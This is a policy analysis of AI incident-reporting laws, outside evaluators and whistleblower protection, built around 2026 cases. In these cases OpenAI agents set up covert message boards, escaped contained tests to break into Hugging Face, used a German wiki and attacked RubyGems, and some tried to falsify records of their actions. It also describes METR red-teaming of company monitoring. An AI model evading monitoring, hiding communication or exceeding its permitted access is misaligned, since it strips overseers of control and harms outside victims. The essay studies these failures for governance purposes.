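California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

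Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. They cover injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

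New York's RAISE Act, whose duties start in January 2027, shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. Both states require the developer to report and let it choose which employee sends the report.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A regulator can therefore learn about an unreleased model before anything goes wrong. But the summary contains the company's own conclusions, so it would leave out any warning sign the company had not understood.

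### What companies had promised by 2025

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. Elsewhere, governments depended on what companies chose to report.

The companies had promised little in public about reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for developers' frameworks for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for OpenAI. OpenAI may still have had an internal procedure, and its later account of the Hugging Face case refers to an existing incident response plan. But government officials could not have learned from public documents when OpenAI would contact them.

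Developers had made more progress on informing one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information on flaws that could compromise the safety of AI, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. A regulator would want to know about all three. The Future of Life Institute could not tell how the companies were using the agreement.

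OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices fit legal requirements such as the EU's Code.

### What happened, and who knew

Most of what is known about OpenAI's incidents comes from two documents the company released on the same day in 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report. Outside researchers and journalists uncovered the rest.

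| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Someone attacks RubyGems, a public library of software packages | RubyGems, but not who was responsible |
| Mid-May | OpenAI's agents start leaving messages on a dormant German wiki | OpenAI's monitoring misses it |
| Late May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One internal team |
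| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity, which staff trace to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call responders |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | Responders and their leaders, who miss the importance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
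| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects its agents' activity, links it to Hugging Face and says so publicly | Everyone |
| 4–5 September | Researchers publish a report on the wiki, and OpenAI confirms it | Everyone |
| 11 September | Researchers link the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents | Everyone |

### Hugging Face

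OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off many of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents left one another messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also found ways onto the internet and searched for solutions to the test. They eventually ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it.

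Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The first came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the test and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

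A second alert on 5 July led to a larger response. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used. Two groups of employees had already seen the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible did not realise that it existed or understand what it meant that agents were cooperating through it. The tests resumed two days after the alert, and on 8 July the agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board.

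The information therefore stopped at the *understanding* stage. People at OpenAI had seen the key behaviour about six weeks before the agents regained internet access, but this never reached anyone who both grasped its importance and could stop the tests. News of Twitter's Android bug and of Roche's unread reports similarly stalled inside each company.

OpenAI quickly disclosed one part of the episode, telling JFrog, which makes the package service, on 6 July about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have long told suppliers about flaws in their products, but they had no such custom for agents that work together against instructions, so they treated the episode as a security fault they could repair.

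Article 55 did not clearly require a report at that stage either. Nobody outside OpenAI appeared to have suffered any harm, so even a fully informed compliance officer might have concluded that the incident was not yet serious. The AI Act has no equivalent of the "emerging safety issue" in medicines law. Better communication inside OpenAI might well have prevented the intrusion, but the regulator would not necessarily have learned anything as a result.

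On 20 July, the day after the alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July. It also reported the incident to the AI Office, although the Office could not fine it until August. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but its response is limited evidence of how it would treat an incident that no outsider knew about. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that its own role would become public.

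OpenAI's changes since the incident mostly address detection and understanding. Before the incident, it had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run this software on the tests involved. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring when it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules also cover when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run. The changes listed in OpenAI's post do not include a rule on when to tell a regulator.

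### The German wiki

The second case concerned DSEwiki, a website for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there by OpenAI's agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used the site for about two months to pass messages to one another. The researchers used the edit history to reconstruct pages that had since disappeared.

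OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Its leaders had known for weeks, while also dealing with criticism over Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. OpenAI called for industry standards on disclosing such events and promised its own standards within weeks.

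OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the agents at the time, but by August the obstacle was the company's decision about whether to report the case. The reason OpenAI gave is a poor one for keeping the case from a regulator. A second, similar incident shows that the first was not a one-off, and it may show that the agents behave this way in more than one setting. Medicines regulators look for this kind of repetition. OpenAI's reason is more reasonable for not making a public announcement, since a company can fairly ask whether readers will learn anything new.

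Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki case to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it did but refused to say when. Later in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported it. Both seem to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, so one of the outlets may have misunderstood which incident report he meant.

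If OpenAI did file a report, it may have been late. The longest deadline in the Code is 15 days, and the company's leaders knew for longer than seems consistent with "without undue delay". OpenAI could reply that no deadline applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm.

### RubyGems

On 12 May a member of RubyGems' security team announced a "major malicious attack" and said the service had paused new sign-ups. The attack involved hundreds of packages, some containing code to exploit security flaws. Four months later, three of the researchers who had worked on the wiki report concluded that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible.

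*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) sets out the evidence linking the packages to OpenAI. Many had "oai" in their names or in the details of their supposed authors, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. Willison found it more convincing that the packages fetched the same sort of files, with similar tricks, as the wiki agents, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Many of the packages were collecting public documents from British government websites. The agents also tried to steal access keys, but it is not clear whether they succeeded.

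OpenAI gave a milder account. It acknowledged that its agents used RubyGems, but described the tasks as harmless and the information they retrieved as public. It said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

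According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible either. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad. OpenAI may have been unable to find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it may have found the attack and chosen not to tell RubyGems.

Information stopped at detection in the first case and at the decision to report in the second. A personal duty to report would put pressure on an officer who knew about RubyGems and kept quiet. It would not help if the company could not tell from its logs which systems its agents had visited, unless the duty also made the officer responsible for the logs, as Thomas Haider was for MoneyGram's reporting system.

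The RubyGems attack also shows that a victim's own report may be of little use by itself. RubyGems detected the attack within hours and announced it the same day, but a European official who read the announcement would have had no reason to connect the attack with an AI developer. Only OpenAI had the records to make that connection quickly.

Five days after the researchers published, OpenAI released the framework it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. OpenAI also released six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is an improvement, because such cases can now become public even if nobody has been harmed. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify. Its disclosures are also addressed to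 the public, so they may leave out details that a regulator could keep confidential.

### Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic itself disclosed its incident, in which its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. It voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which then decided it needed more. At least from outside, the obstacle appears to have been the content of the disclosure. A company can report an incident early without giving the regulator enough information to judge how serious the failure was.

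### How the Commission responded

In early September Regnier warned developers that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures the company planned to take. This suggests that the first reports lacked detail on how the companies would prevent a repeat, though Regnier did not criticise any particular report.

After its general requests in August, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had by then voluntarily provided documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. The Commission's first round of questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers test models in environments that the models cannot break out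 of.

According to Uuk, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The first question suggests that developers hadn't reported every relevant incident, since the AI Office could otherwise have counted them itself. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This information is relevant to risk, but Article 55 doesn't require developers to volunteer it, because it describes a weakening safeguard rather than an event.

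On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc adds that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

The Hugging Face case therefore reached the last step, *the regulator's response*, and was still there more than four months after OpenAI announced it. Some of the delay has innocent explanations. The Commission's enforcement powers were new, OpenAI published its full account only on 26 August, and the AI Office has few staff. Bank supervisors took longer to act on what they knew about Silicon Valley Bank. But a developer can train and release a new model in four months, so a regulator working at this pace may be investigating safeguards the developer has already replaced.

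The AI Office also has few ways to check what the companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The RubyGems case supports this, because the AI Office learned more from three outside researchers working from public traces than from the company's formal reports.

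### What counts as serious

OpenAI reported the most damaging case but not RubyGems or, according to Euractiv, the wiki. Euractiv infers from these choices that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

The Code's text gives OpenAI some support. The agents on the wiki filled an abandoned website with messages, which is hardly serious harm to property. RubyGems is a closer case because the attack forced a widely used service to pause sign-ups, but that falls well short of an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agents succeeded in stealing access keys, the attack might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but OpenAI says it could not confirm that they had even tried. So OpenAI both holds the evidence and decides whether it is strong enough to trigger its own duty to report.

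There are decent reasons for a high threshold. OpenAI runs enormous numbers of agents, and many of them try to cheat on their tasks in small ways. If OpenAI reported every attempt, the AI Office would start to take its reports less seriously. A threshold based on harm is also fairly easy to apply once the harm has happened.

Harm is a poor measure of what an incident reveals about a model. The agents cooperated in much the same way in May and July, but in July their cooperation got them into another company's servers, partly because of which flaws they happened to find. A rule that requires a report only in the second case means the AI Office learns about dangerous behaviour only after it has done damage.

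Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right, and the wiki may already be an example. A company's duty to disclose how close an incident came to causing harm gets weaker the more successfully the company contains it.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

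A company could also argue that it did not have to report any of these incidents, however serious. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents were in training runs and tests, and OpenAI never planned to sell the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, calls the case the most consequential AI security incident to date but concludes that the exemption probably puts it outside the Act's reporting duty. On this reading, the Act's reporting rules do not cover the kind of event they seem designed for.

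The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports doubt over how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, because OpenAI was not trying to gather data from Hugging Face's servers. But the main justification for the exemption is that a contained test can't hurt outsiders, and that no longer holds once a test has reached someone else's computers.

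The Commission has an easier argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that this model has been released and is available in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, so it should not cover tests of one that customers can already buy. GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part in the intrusion as a whole, as OpenAI could answer, but agents running on it copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. The argument would not apply to an incident that involved only unreleased models.

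A broader argument, made by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, would cover those too. It holds that the Act may apply to models that a company uses internally and never releases. One of the Act's recitals gives this view some support. It exempts a company's own model if the model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. This implies that a model that does essential work behind a product might be covered even if no customer uses it directly. AI now writes much of the leading developers' code, so this reading could extend the Act's reach considerably. But a recital is not an operative rule, as the dispute over GDPR representatives showed, and an experimental model in a cybersecurity test is some way from being a finished product.

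People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that a company reported too little or too late. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act applies that broadly.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case anyway, which avoided a public argument about the exemption. That argument will matter more when only the developer knows about an incident. A company lawyer who wanted to keep such an incident quiet could cite both the exemption and the vague definition of a serious incident, and might currently succeed. MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts now ask whether the EU should amend the Act to cover models still in testing.

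## Staff who deal with outside evaluators, and whistleblowing

Much of what outsiders know about risks inside AI developers came from employees who shared it with outside evaluators, not from incident reports or answers to the AI Office. These evaluators are private organisations that test developers' models and safeguards. The most prominent is METR, a non-profit that has assessed risks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

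Unlike a regulator, an outside evaluator can't demand a document, order a company to repair a safeguard or fine anyone. It can enter a developer's offices only by invitation, whereas resident bank supervisors have a legal right to be in a bank's offices. METR gives the AI Office technical help, but that doesn't entitle METR to pass on what a developer has shown it in confidence.

Evaluators can still learn things that a regulator would want to know. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in spring 2026, along with unpublished information such as how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require developers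 to report such a finding.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

Most evaluators have tested models from outside, through an online interface. In an *embedded assessment*, they work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies a METR project at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a frontier developer.

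One METR employee spent three weeks *red-teaming* (attacking to find weaknesses) some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and METR published an account on 26 March. The review covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring, so it provides little evidence about how well the rest worked.

Anthropic had no duty to report these weaknesses as an incident, but the AI Office could have learned of them from METR's website. The website is a poor substitute for a report, though it would have given the Office something to ask about.

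METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did a similar review at OpenAI. One employee from each spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring misbehaving agents, and they too found new vulnerabilities. Both developers employ many more people on safety than the one or two who did these reviews. A longer review would probably have found more.

### Six days at OpenAI

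The best-documented case is the investigation that followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for an independent analysis, which ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe their methods and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

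OpenAI set the scope. The team could examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. It could not examine:

- earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, or its plans to prevent another

A regulator would probably start with that list. The team could explain in detail what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had missed its earlier warnings.

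The original plan was for a two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI supplied about 285 *transcripts* (records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning), which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could easily have left out agents that had misbehaved in other ways. The team pointed out gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited it back twice in August and provided a much larger set. By the end, the team had read about 1,300 transcripts, partly with AI, and believed it had a little over 90 percent of the relevant agents' activity on their main message board.

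This was a good result for outsiders with no legal powers. The exchange took 18 days from the first visit to the last. A regulator can also reply that an answer is incomplete, but its staff are seldom in the same building as the people who collected the data when they do so.

The team could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers too. It also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. Because the records were far too long for three people to read, the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team caught these agents making mistakes and said it could not rule out that they had lied.

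The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, several of whom said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. OpenAI described some of that earlier behaviour in its own report on the same day. Even so, the remark shows why conversations with staff are valuable, since a researcher explaining what happened in July may also mention what happened in May, which a liaison answering a written question about July has no reason to do.

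The published report found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except the general terms of the project. The private version contained more than a hundred direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published, to protect its intellectual property. The team paraphrased others, and stated that it had noted in the report any other removal important to its conclusions.

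METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. An examiner at the New York Fed had the same worry about criticising Goldman Sachs, although the Fed, unlike METR, could have returned without an invitation.

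The report was useful to people with more formal authority. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI to demand fuller answers, pointing out that METR listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. In September, outside researchers answered much of that question by exposing the German wiki and RubyGems cases. Evaluators who list what they could not establish can help officials know what to ask.

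### The dismissal of three researchers

All of this depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. OpenAI replied the next morning. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

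According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

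These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI may have dismissed Korbak for mishandling sensitive information, and that information may have been something he told METR. They disagree about whether he did anything wrong and whether that was why he lost his job.

The public evidence isn't enough to settle either point. OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the researchers broke, what they shared or who received it. It is also unclear whether METR received anything its agreement with OpenAI did not allow, whether a manager had approved the communications, and whether they concerned the Hugging Face investigation. The published accounts contain almost nothing about what Wang in particular did.

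Companies have reason to be careful about what they share with evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably object if an employee gave an evaluator secrets it didn't need, even if the employee meant well.

But someone in Korbak's position passes sensitive information to outsiders as part of the job. Unless the company has written down what they may share and who decides doubtful cases, it can later call a routine disclosure a breach. EU law protects data protection officers, and will soon protect anti-money-laundering compliance officers, but those protections don't cover an employee whose job is to deal with METR. If the company dismisses that employee, it doesn't have to explain why to a regulator.

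The case may matter most for the people who do this work next. Even if OpenAI was entirely right, its staff have now heard that they can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator. The safest response for them is to send every answer through a lawyer, which would give METR the sort of agreed account that bank examiners get from a liaison team. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint dedicated liaisons to coordinate embedded assessments and save everyone time. That is sensible for booking meetings and arranging computer access, but evaluators should still be able to speak to engineers without the liaison present.

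The three researchers feared that messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. The dismissals did not stop OpenAI's cooperation with METR and Redwood altogether, since METR published the results of their three-week review of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October. Outsiders have no good way of knowing whether OpenAI's staff now speak less freely.

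### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in opening its offices to evaluators, but it also kept control over what they could publish. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic says it wants to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. It argued that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

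METR had already spent much of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with three in March. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI, though both gave it free use of their models.

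METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Regulators need to know this too, because a developer improving its models that quickly is even more likely to have replaced its safeguards before an investigation ends.

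According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely.

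Anthropic has a respectable reason for withholding the evidence. If it revealed how it had doubled its pace, competitors could copy the method, and the whole industry would have less time to make each new model safe. Secrecy also helps the company commercially by protecting its advantage over rivals. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, because they can't judge how useful the evidence would be to a competitor without seeing it.

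The agreement limited the damage by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The report also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. Even METR's other staff had to take the removed material on trust. Cotra (2026) had not seen the full report, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told them that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

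METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report that Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

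Anthropic's reason for the redactions doesn't apply to the AI Office, which must keep such information confidential and doesn't build competing models. The Office could ask Anthropic for the missing evidence. It can tell from METR's notice that the evidence exists, which is more than a regulator usually learns from a document that a company has edited.

### Reporting without the company's permission

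An employee who thinks the official contact is hiding something can go straight to an authority. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts reports in any official EU language. It lets people stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Officials may need to ask such questions to understand a technical report, such as a message about a monitoring failure.

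Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report a breach to an authority without first raising it inside the company. The directive protects workers who turn out to be mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably thought they had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. If an employer then dismisses them, the employer must prove it had another good reason.

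That last rule would help in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the employer cites its policy on sensitive information and the employee suspects a different motive. But the directive works through the national laws of EU member states. It should protect someone in OpenAI's Dublin office, but most of the people who know how its models behave work in California. A researcher in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but if fired for it, could have trouble using European law to get the job back.

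California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors at least quarterly.

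These rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak might have qualified, but an engineer in another department who happened to find a problem probably would not. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of the law, but not for reporting a danger that was legal. SB 53's employee protections also exclude contractors and METR's staff when they work at a developer, even though METR's staff may know more about the developer's safeguards than most of its employees do.

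The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American investment markets, also has a rule that is not specific to AI. It forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for threatening, in a form, to discipline staff who discussed internal investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced.

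In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke the same rule. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office that month asked OpenAI whether it followed the practices it required of its suppliers, which had to ban retaliation and give workers a way to raise concerns.

The securities rule matters more now that Anthropic describes its safety thresholds in filings to investors. An employee who knew that one of those statements was false could tell the SEC, and might receive a reward if the case led to large penalties. But the SEC is mainly concerned with whether companies are honest with investors, so a developer would not be penalized under this rule for a serious danger that it described accurately in its filing.

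### Legal dangers and private evaluators

Many facts that a safety regulator would want to know don't involve a breach of any law. For example, an engineer might find that a company's monitoring software misses most attempts at sabotage. If the company is already repairing the software, the engineer may have no breach to report under the EU directive, although the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. SB 53 does cover dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic ones, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. To be covered by SB 53, the engineer would have to argue that the faulty software creates a specific and substantial danger of such a disaster.

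The German wiki case would have raised the same difficulty. An OpenAI employee in Europe who reported it in August would have had protection if they reasonably believed the company was breaking its duty to report a serious incident, but few people want to risk their careers on how a vague definition is interpreted.

Anonymity is of limited help to whistleblowers. Only a few people may know the details that would make a report convincing, so managers can often guess who sent it. If the sender leaves those details out, the AI Office may not be able to tell the report from a rumour.

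None of these laws clearly protects an employee who gives information to a private evaluator. The EU directive protects reports to authorities and, in some circumstances, public disclosures, but METR is not an authority, and telling it something in confidence doesn't make the information public. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include evaluators, and the securities rule covers only communications with the SEC. An OpenAI researcher who secretly sent a document to California's attorney general might therefore be safer than a colleague who gave the same document to METR, which the company had invited in.

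## Options for a reporting role at frontier AI developers

Neither EU nor Californian law clearly requires a developer to tell anyone when its AI agents do something worrying that nobody yet understands. Researchers have proposed several roles that might close this gap, and the laws on banks and medicines suggest others. A legislature could combine any of these five designs:

- an authorised representative with guaranteed access to the developer's records, who can warn the AI Office without resigning
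- a named safety officer who controls incident monitoring
- an individual with a personal legal duty to report
- independent supervisors inside the company who can take a concern to government
- a confidential recipient of reports that has no power to punish

### An alert nobody can explain

Suppose the developer in Toronto is testing how well its agents can find software flaws. The agents are supposed to have no internet access. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the monitoring team notices that a few test machines are sending data to outside addresses. A badly configured software update could cause this, or the agents may have found a way to get online. Nobody has reported any harm, and the test has two more weeks to run.

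OpenAI was in a similar position in May 2026, when staff saw forbidden internet access but didn't grasp what it meant. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording the time between such a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it.

The Toronto developer could probably stay silent without breaking the AI Act. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But on Monday morning nobody knows whether a breach has occurred, and the guidelines don't make clear whether near misses count.

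Any rule whose deadline starts only when someone understands the problem would fail in the same way. Drug safety law avoids this by starting the 15-day deadline when anyone at the company receives a report, and a rule for AI could start its deadline at the alert. The deadlines in the rest of this example are illustrative unless they come from an existing law.

### A representative that can warn without resigning

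At present, the Vienna firm that represents the developer can report a breach only if it stops representing the developer. An amended Article 54 could follow money laundering law, which lets an officer report and stay in the job, and medicines law, under which reporting covers dangers even if the company has done nothing wrong.

The firm would get access to the developer's incident log and the right to question the staff who write it. If an entry suggested that agents might have got around a control, the firm would have three working days to tell the AI Office, the same deadline as for an emerging safety issue with a medicine. A developer that then dropped the firm would have to tell the AI Office why.

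Suppose the firm reads the log every Friday and finds the entry "unexplained outbound traffic, probably misconfiguration". If it decides to warn the AI Office, the Office hears by the following Wednesday. But a lawyer in Vienna is unlikely to know whether that explanation is sound, and a firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to accept it.

The developer can also fairly object that the log of a cybersecurity test should stay secret because it may describe working methods of attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls for outside evaluators that would help, such as having them read sensitive files on the company's devices and take no copies away. These controls work best in the developer's offices. If the Vienna firm hired engineers who could understand the log and sent them to Toronto to read it, the firm would be close to a supervisor while being paid by the company it supervised.

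### A safety officer in charge of monitoring

Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer who could do this. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

A law could extend this role to the company's own alerts, giving the officer the kind of authority over monitoring that a drug company's qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) has over its safety system. The officer would decide which systems to monitor and who receives the alerts, and could stop a test.

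In Toronto, the monitoring team would have to tell the officer about the traffic within an hour, without first working out what it meant. The officer would pause the test and ask other teams whether they had seen anything similar. At OpenAI, two groups of employees had seen the agents' message board before the tests resumed, so that question might have been enough.

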